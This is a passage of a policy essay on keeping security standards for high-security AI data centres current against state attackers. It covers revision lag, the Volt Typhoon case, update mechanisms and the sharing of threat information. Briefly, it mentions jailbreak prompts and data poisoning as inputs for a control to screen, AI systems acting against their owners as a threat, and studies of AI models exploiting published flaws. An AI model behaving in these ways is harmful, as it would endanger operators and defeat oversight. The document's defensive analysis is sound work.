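Cost is a weaker excuse for AI companies. The American Security Project estimates that closing the gaps in American AI infrastructure by 2030 would take at least $500 billion more for computing and $2 billion more for cyber and physical defences, which would add 0.4 per cent to the computing bill. The $2 billion is a rough national total and almost certainly doesn't cover SL5. At that level, the research time that companies lose to isolated networks and supervised access may matter more than the expense.

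## Revising a standard as state operations change

Operators bear these costs to meet rules based on the attacks their drafters knew about. States keep changing their methods, so an operator can comply fully with a standard that doesn't address the latest one. The revision lag is the time from the first use of an attack method until the facilities covered by a standard have implemented its requirements for countering that method.

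### Five delays

The lag is the sum of five delays:

revision lag = time undetected + time to public disclosure + drafting + adoption + rebuilding

At first, only the attackers know about a new attack method. Then a company or an intelligence agency discovers it but doesn't disclose it for a while. Once the method is public, a standards body can write a requirement, and someone with authority over the facilities has to make it apply to them. Finally, the facilities have to buy, install or build what it requires.

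One example is Volt Typhoon, the Chinese group that used neglected gateways and old home routers to hide in American infrastructure. In February 2024 CISA and its partners reported that the group had kept footholds in some victims' networks "for at least five years", which puts the earliest known access at about February 2019. The New York Times reported that Microsoft and American intelligence agencies detected the intruders around February 2023, and Microsoft named the group publicly on 24 May 2023. On 5 February 2026 CISA ordered federal civilian agencies to remove unsupported gateways, allowing 12 months for the models on its list and 18 months for the rest, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy.

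| Delay | From and to | Length | What could shorten it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undetected | February 2019 to February 2023 | 48 months | Better monitoring and more searches for intruders |
| To public disclosure | February to May 2023 | 3 months | Quicker sharing by agencies and companies |
| Drafting | May 2023 to February 2026 | 32 months | A faster revision cycle |
| Adoption | Immediate for federal civilian agencies | 0 | Contracts or laws that bring in new versions automatically |
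| Rebuilding | February 2026 to August 2027 | 18 months | Money, spare equipment, parts that are easy to replace |
| Total | | 101 months, or about 8½ years | |

The start date is the least certain. *China-linked APT Volt Typhoon remained undetected for years in US infrastructure* (Paganini, 2024) repeats the five-year figure but also dates the group's activity to mid-2021, which would cut the total to about six years. It isn't public whether the earliest intrusions involved unsupported devices, and CISA issued its directive in response to several campaigns. The total is therefore a rough measure of how long the government took to deal with one weakness.

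A faster revision cycle would have shortened only the drafting. If CISA had drafted the revision in 3 months instead of 32, the lag would have fallen from 101 months to 72. Faster drafting could not have shortened the half of the lag that passed before the public knew the group existed.

Advice came well before the binding rule. The US agencies and their allies published a first advisory on the day Microsoft named the group. CISA's February 2024 advisory, issued two years before the directive, listed planning for the end of equipment's supported life among four actions to take immediately. The directive's background text, reprinted by Intelligence Community News, cites a White House policy, Circular A-130, that requires agencies to phase out unsupported systems "as rapidly as possible". That wording dates from 2016, almost a decade before the directive. The directive added a list of devices,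 dates and progress checks.

A private AI data centre has no deadline for adopting the directive. In the accompanying fact sheet, CISA, the FBI and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre "strongly encourage" other organisations to follow it, but those organisations do not have to.

### How existing rules keep up

Standards bodies and regulators already use several mechanisms to update their requirements, and they differ enormously in speed.

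| Mechanism | Real case | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed review cycle | ISO/IEC 27001 | Nine years between the last two editions, then three years for certified companies to switch |
| Rolling releases | NIST SP 800-53, Release 5.2.0 | 82 days from presidential order to publication |
| Live list with repair deadlines | CISA's catalogue of exploited flaws | For one gateway flaw, 23 days from disclosure to listing and one day to fix it |
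| Directives that expire | US pipeline security | First directive three weeks after the attack; renewal about once a year |
| Adjustable values in fixed controls | Thiergart and colleagues' SL5 draft | Whenever the overlay's authors publish a new value |
| Tests built on current intelligence | The Bank of England's CBEST | New attack scenarios for each test |

ISO reviews each of its standards at least every five years, but a review can leave the text unchanged. It published new editions of ISO/IEC 27001 in October 2013 and October 2022, and certified organisations had until 31 October 2025 to move to the later one. In early 2025, a company could therefore still hold a valid certificate for the 2013 edition. The 2022 edition added a control on collecting threat intelligence, which suggests that ISO knew threats could change between editions.

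NIST used to update SP 800-53, its catalogue of security controls, only by replacing the whole document every few years, but it now also publishes small releases between revisions. On 6 June 2025 a presidential order required NIST to add guidance on deploying software patches securely and reliably. NIST took comments for two weeks and published Release 5.2.0 on 27 August. The release added three items, on log formats, finding the root cause of flaws, and designing systems to survive attacks. Publication completes the drafting, but everyone who relies on the catalogue still has to adopt the change.

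CISA's catalogue goes further by setting a deadline for fixing each flaw. Under the 2021 directive that created the catalogue, agencies normally had two weeks to fix a newly listed flaw. In July 2025 CISA gave them one day to fix Citrix Bleed 2, a flaw in Citrix gateways. But CISA lists a flaw only when it has evidence of attacks, so the listing comes too late for the first victims. It listed the MegaRAC flaw in server controllers about three months after the flaw was disclosed. The catalogue also doesn't cover stolen passwords, and an intruder would probably use one to get into the cooling contractor's account.

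The pipeline directives followed the ransomware attack of 7 May 2021 on Colonial Pipeline, which stopped much of the fuel supply to the US east coast. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) can issue urgent directives without first asking for comments. By the end of May it had ordered operators to report incidents, and in July it ordered detailed protective measures. Operators complained that some of the measures didn't suit their control equipment. Because the July directive lasted only a year, TSA had to reconsider it in 2022, and replaced many of the measures with required results that operators could achieve in their own way. It did not propose a permanent rule until November 2024. An expiry date forces regulators to check whether a rushed rule still makes sense, though they can also get used to renewing temporary rules instead of writing permanent ones.

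Adjustable values fill the blanks that NIST leaves in its controls. One control in SP 800-53 requires an organisation to look for "unsanctioned information" when data crosses between security domains, and lets the organisation decide what that means. Thiergart and colleagues define it as attempts to poison training data, jailbreak prompts that bypass a model's restrictions, and other inputs designed to fool a model. NIST published the control's current wording in 2020, before jailbreak prompts were widely known, and the draft applies the control to them without changing that wording. Whoever sets a value can also weaken it, so every change to a baseline should be published with a reason.

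CBEST, which the Bank of England launched in 2014, updates the test without changing the rules. An accredited intelligence firm studies who is likely to attack a particular bank and how, and a separate team then uses those methods against the bank's live systems. If a state starts breaking in through maintenance contractors, the next test can include that route even if no rule mentions it. A full test takes months and needs scarce specialists, so it is better suited to a few dozen important sites than to every small one.

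### A revision that has not reached contractors

A new edition of a standard can exist for years without affecting the companies it was written for. Level 2 of CMMC, the Pentagon's certification scheme, still assesses contractors against Revision 2 of NIST's SP 800-171, which dates from February 2020, although NIST published Revision 3 on 14 May 2024.

The Pentagon's contract terms had required contractors to follow the version of the standard that was current when it invited bids. Twelve days before Revision 3 came out, the Pentagon changed the terms to keep contractors on Revision 2. The CMMC regulation, published that October, also names Revision 2. Under US federal rules, a regulation that refers to an outside document adopts only the edition it names, so assessors can't move to Revision 3 until the Pentagon amends the regulation. It still hasn't done so, more than two and a half years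 after NIST finished the new text.

Revision 3 adds a group of requirements on supply-chain risk, but under the freeze a contractor can pass a Level 2 assessment without meeting them. The freeze therefore affects the most important attack routes outside an AI data centre.

The Pentagon had good reasons to wait, because contractors had spent years preparing for one list and assessors had trained on it. In April 2025 it published the values it wants in Revision 3's blanks, which suggests that it intends to switch eventually, but nothing forces it to choose a date. It would be better for each new release to apply by default 12 months after publication, unless the authority in charge objects and explains why. Revision 3 would then have applied from May 2025. Private contracts could use this default immediately, but a federal regulation would still need an amendment for each release.

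### Buildings and chips need years of notice

The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues prioritises requirements that need a long lead time. A rule about shielded walls comes too late if the data centre has already been built, and chip makers need years to develop new security features.

A Red Zone, the draft's hardened room for protected information, needs walls, floor and ceiling that form one continuous barrier. It has no windows unless a safety code requires them. It needs shielding against stray radio signals, as well as power equipment that stops outsiders from using the supply line to infer what the computers are doing. Adding all this to a hall full of working accelerators would probably mean emptying the hall first.

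The operator also has to decide early which threats to guard against, because the draft applies different ICD 705 rules for rooms that hold classified information depending on the threat. The rules for guarding only against theft of weights and encryption keys change if the operator also wants to guard against sabotage, theft of algorithms, or AI systems that act against their owner. An operator that plans only for theft in 2026 and starts worrying about sabotage in 2028 could find that its building doesn't meet the rules for the new threat.

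Suppose, for illustration, that shielding costs 5 units during construction and 40 units to add later, including the lost computing time. Building it in is cheaper on average if the chance of needing it is more than 12.5 per cent (5 ÷ 40). The real threshold is lower, because a company that has to retrofit also spends months without the protection.

Rules that are slow to change should therefore favour things that stay useful whatever attackers do, such as spare space, separate cable ducts and replaceable parts. Encryption shows why parts should be replaceable. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses as AI and quantum computing* reports that Anthropic found a way that quantum computers could attack even post-quantum encryption. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, which assesses such research, considers the threat largely hypothetical for now. But a chip that can use only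 one post-quantum encryption method could become obsolete if the threat becomes real. A construction rule should require a safe way to change encryption methods and leave the choice of method to a part of the standard that can be revised quickly.

### How quickly attackers use a new flaw

Other requirements have to change much faster, because attackers now often exploit a flaw before the vendor has fixed it. Mandiant has published averages for the time between a patch's release and the first known attack on the flaw it fixes.

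| Period | Average first exploitation |
|---|---|
| 2018–19 | 63 days after the patch |
| 2020 to early 2021 | 44 days after |
| 2021–22 | 32 days after |
| 2023 | 5 days after |
| 2025 | 7 days before |

These averages cover only the minority of flaws that attackers are known to have used, and a few that were used in secret for months can pull the average down sharply. VulnCheck, a company that tracks exploited flaws, measures from public disclosure instead. It found that attackers had used about 29 per cent of the flaws on its 2025 list on or before the day of disclosure, up from about 24 per cent the year before. So the trend is real, but for most of these flaws defenders still had some time between disclosure and the first known attack.

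AI probably shortens that time further. In 2024 researchers at the University of Illinois found that GPT-4 could exploit 87 per cent of 15 known flaws when given their public descriptions, but only 7 per cent without them. So the descriptions helped the model far more than they would help a skilled human who could find the flaws alone. In 2025 two Israeli researchers, Efi Weiss and Nahman Khayet, described an AI system that produced working attacks on published flaws in about 15 minutes, for roughly a dollar each. Models have improved a great deal since then.

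It is harder to say how much of the trend in real attacks comes from AI. Mandiant's average had already halved by 2022, before capable AI models were widely available. The heads of the cyber agencies of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand warned in a statement published by the NSA on 22 June 2026 that AI is "rapidly transforming cyber risk". Riley, in *National security depends on reauthorized cyber-threat sharing law*, reports a similar warning from 35 American industry groups that AI systems are "collapsing the window" between finding a weakness and attacking it. The groups were lobbying for a law, and the quoted passages contain no measurements. AI also helps defenders find flaws first, and write and test patches.

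If attacks begin seven days before a patch is released and a rule allows 14 days to install it, a site is exposed for 21 days. A three-day limit would reduce that to 10 days, but even instant patching would leave the site exposed for the first seven. For gateways, an order should therefore take effect when a serious flaw becomes public, even without proof of attacks, and should allow operators to disconnect the device until a patch exists. Before the flaw is public, protection depends on defences that work against unknown flaws, such as a separate login for the management network.

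### A standard with three speeds

A standard should not change more often than facilities can comply. If a data centre takes three years to build and the rules for walls change every year, it will open three editions behind. But a long revision cycle delays the response to new threats. If an attack method appears at a random point in the cycle, the next revision is half a cycle away on average, which is two and a half years for a five-year cycle and six months for a yearly one. No single cycle suits both shielded walls and a hacked firewall, so the standard needs separate layers revised on different schedules.

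| Layer | Examples | When it changes | Time to comply | Who would trigger a change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Construction and chips | Shielding, separate ducts, roots of trust, replaceable encryption | Every five years | Applies to designs started at least a year later | NIST and CAISSI, after consulting builders and chip makers |
| Controls | Log retention, contractors' sessions, data-rate caps, support dates for gateways | Every year, on a fixed date | Six to twelve months | NIST and CAISSI, after a review of the year's incidents and tests |
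| Orders | Patch, disconnect, search for intruders, change keys | At any time | Hours to weeks | CISA, on its own evidence or a warning from the NSA |

The periods are judgements, and an authority could reasonably choose others. Each order should expire after six months unless CISA renews it or the yearly release incorporates it. Existing buildings would keep their original construction rules, but a site that could no longer resist the attackers its class is meant to stop would have to move its most valuable models elsewhere.

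In the Volt Typhoon case, the fastest layer could have produced an order in May 2023 to search for intruders and remove unsupported gateways within three months. The lag would have been 48 + 3 + 0 + 0 + 3 = 54 months instead of 101. The 2024 release could then have made removing such devices a permanent duty. This timeline assumes that CISA had a list of devices ready and that operators could buy replacements in time. Buying them in time would be easier for a data centre with 20 gateways than for the whole federal government.

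The slower layers partly exist already. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for new technical standards for high-security AI data centres. NIST published its first draft a year later, and Guo and Tomlinson describe that draft as groundwork for guidelines still to come. If revisions to the other standards presented at NIST's July workshop come out on different dates, operators could face conflicting versions, so a shared release date would help. Thiergart and colleagues copy NIST's control text word for word, and will have to check it against each new release of the catalogue.

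Emergency response is the fastest layer of revision, but nobody is in charge of it. CISA can order federal civilian agencies to act, but not private data centres. On 15 October 2025 it issued an emergency directive after a state-backed group stole source code and details of unfixed flaws from F5, which makes equipment that manages network traffic. Agencies had a week to update the most important products. FedRAMP's *Responding to CISA Emergency Directive 26-01* (2025) passed the directive on to the cloud companies that serve the government, but it only "requested" that they look for affected devices, and the request did not go to AI companies outside FedRAMP.

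Congress would have to pass a law before CISA could order private operators to act. The British bill on network security would let a minister give such directions to regulated firms when national security is at risk. Until the United States has a similar law, customers and insurers could write contracts that require operators to follow CISA's emergency directives.

An order also has to allow for equipment that nobody can fix in time. In its December 2026 advice on encryption, the NSA told agencies to isolate and monitor any system that "cannot be remediated immediately", according to CBS News. A data centre could do the same with an old chiller controller until a planned shutdown.

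### Where the warnings come from

An authority can act on a new attack method only if somebody tells it about the method. Intelligence agencies see some state operations long before the public does, and companies see attacks on their own networks, but both have reasons not to share what they see.

Congress sought more help from the NSA in Section 6601 of the defence act for fiscal 2026, which AGORA reproduces in *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6601 ("Artificial Intelligence security guidance")* (2025). The NSA's director must develop guidance on defending AI technologies against theft by hostile states. The guidance must identify weaknesses that states could use for theft or sabotage, identify the parts of the supply chain that would help a rival most, and set out strategies for detecting attacks and recovering from them. The director may work with companies and researchers who volunteer, and may provide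 them with computing resources.

The section's timing rules are weak for a standard that has to keep up with state operations. The NSA "shall publish, and may update from time to time" the guidance, which makes updates optional. The section sets no deadline for the first edition, and no public version seems to exist a year after the act became law. The director can also choose to release the guidance only in classified form, which most of an AI company's engineers could not read.

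The NSA's AI security centre, now the Super Intelligence Security Center, is the natural place for this work. NSA's *Super Intelligence Security Center* commits the centre to intelligence-driven work with industry and describes its purpose as protecting national security systems and defence contractors. An AI company that sells nothing to the military is not clearly part of that group, although Section 6601 lets the director share the guidance with any private organisation.

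Information from companies depends partly on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. The law allows companies to share signs of an attack with the government and, according to the Congressional Research Service, with each other. It protects them from some lawsuits for sharing, including antitrust claims. Hunton's *Congress Extends Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Through September 2026* adds that the law limits how regulators can use the information and protects legal privilege. Without such protection, a company's lawyers might advise it to say nothing about a stolen contractor login until they had studied the risks, and the attack could be over by then.

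The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 (CISA 2015) expired on 30 September 2025, and Congress has since revived it for a few months at a time. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Congress Extends CISA 2015 Through September 2026* (2026) warns that the lapses and short renewals make it hard for companies to know whether they can rely on the law. The act now runs until 11 December 2026, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. Government funding runs out on the same day, and Defense Daily's *Trump Says $1.5 Trillion Defense Request 'Cannot Be Cut'* reports that lawmakers had still not agreed on spending totals in early December.

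The House's defence bill would extend the cyber information-sharing law through 2035, add a definition of AI and require the government to maintain its ability to share warnings in real time. In the Senate, Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, has blocked a long renewal. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) reports that Paul wants the renewal to ban the government from pressuring social media companies over what people post.

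The uncertainty seems to have done less damage than critics feared. Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that exchange such information, told Roll Call that sharing had not changed much, though the law's status may have discouraged new organisations from starting. He also reported fewer alerts from CISA and said that NIST now adds explanatory detail to only some of the flaws in its database. He blamed both on cuts in staff and funding. Renewing the law would fix neither problem, and an AI data centre waiting for an urgent order would notice the drop in alerts before the missing detail in the database.

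AI companies also have new kinds of information to share. In September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and CISA published an advisory on distillation, in which a company trains its model on the answers of a rival's model. ExecutiveGov's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of China AI Distillation Campaigns* reports that the advisory named six Chinese companies and dated the activity to at least late 2024, so the official advice came more than a year and a half after the activity began. The agencies asked AI companies to compare information about suspicious accounts with one another and with cloud platforms. Daniel thinks the 2015 law's definitions could cover much of what AI requires, but he would add distillation attacks explicitly.

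Secrecy can delay disclosure even when everyone behaves responsibly. F5 discovered the theft on 9 August 2025, and the Justice Department let it postpone public disclosure until 15 October. Those 67 days gave F5 time to prepare patches, but its customers went on using equipment whose flaws a foreign state might have been studying. The government could reduce this risk by telling operators what to do without revealing all the evidence. For example, it could order them to disconnect a certain gateway by Friday without explaining how an agency learned about the danger. A few employees with security clearances at each large operator could see enough of the evidence to judge whether the order makes sense.

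### Change, secrecy and the last attack

Frequent revision also has drawbacks. Staff who are always preparing for the next version have less time to apply the current one, and hurried changes can do damage. On 19 July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. If an urgent firmware update were faulty, an operator that installed it on every server at once could shut down more of its data centre than most attackers could. Orders should therefore let operators test an update on a few machines first, as long as they isolate the others in the meantime.

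Requirements accumulate unless revisions also remove them. NIST cut SP 800-171 from 110 requirements to 97 in Revision 3, partly by merging some. The standard's maintainers could be required to review the oldest controls before each yearly release and drop those that no longer help. For small contractors, the operator could handle most changes by updating the laptops it lends them.

A second worry is that a public order reveals to attackers what defenders have found. The attackers might then delete evidence, switch to another foothold or act before they lose access. This worry is justified for orders to search for intruders, and is a reason for short deadlines like the one CISA set in the Cisco campaign. CISA could also send such an order privately to the largest sites a few days before publishing it, but every day of secrecy leaves other sites exposed, and a leak is likely once hundreds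 of people know. Most yearly rules reveal almost nothing, because a requirement to keep logs for longer or to replace old gateways doesn't show which intruder prompted it.

Rules written after incidents prepare operators for attacks that have already happened. CISA's directive on unsupported gateways, for example, would not have stopped the Cisco campaign. A state can also read a published standard and look for what it doesn't cover.

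Old attacks still work, however. Salt Typhoon and the intruders at the Littleton utility both used known flaws. Fixing such flaws forces a state to use its better tools, which it may prefer to save. The standard can deal with new methods by requiring results that don't depend on how the attacker gets in. For example, the chillers should keep the hall safe even if somebody has taken over the building-management system, and one stolen login should never be enough to copy the weights. Testers can check both requirements by being given access at the start of an exercise, as if an unknown method had already worked.
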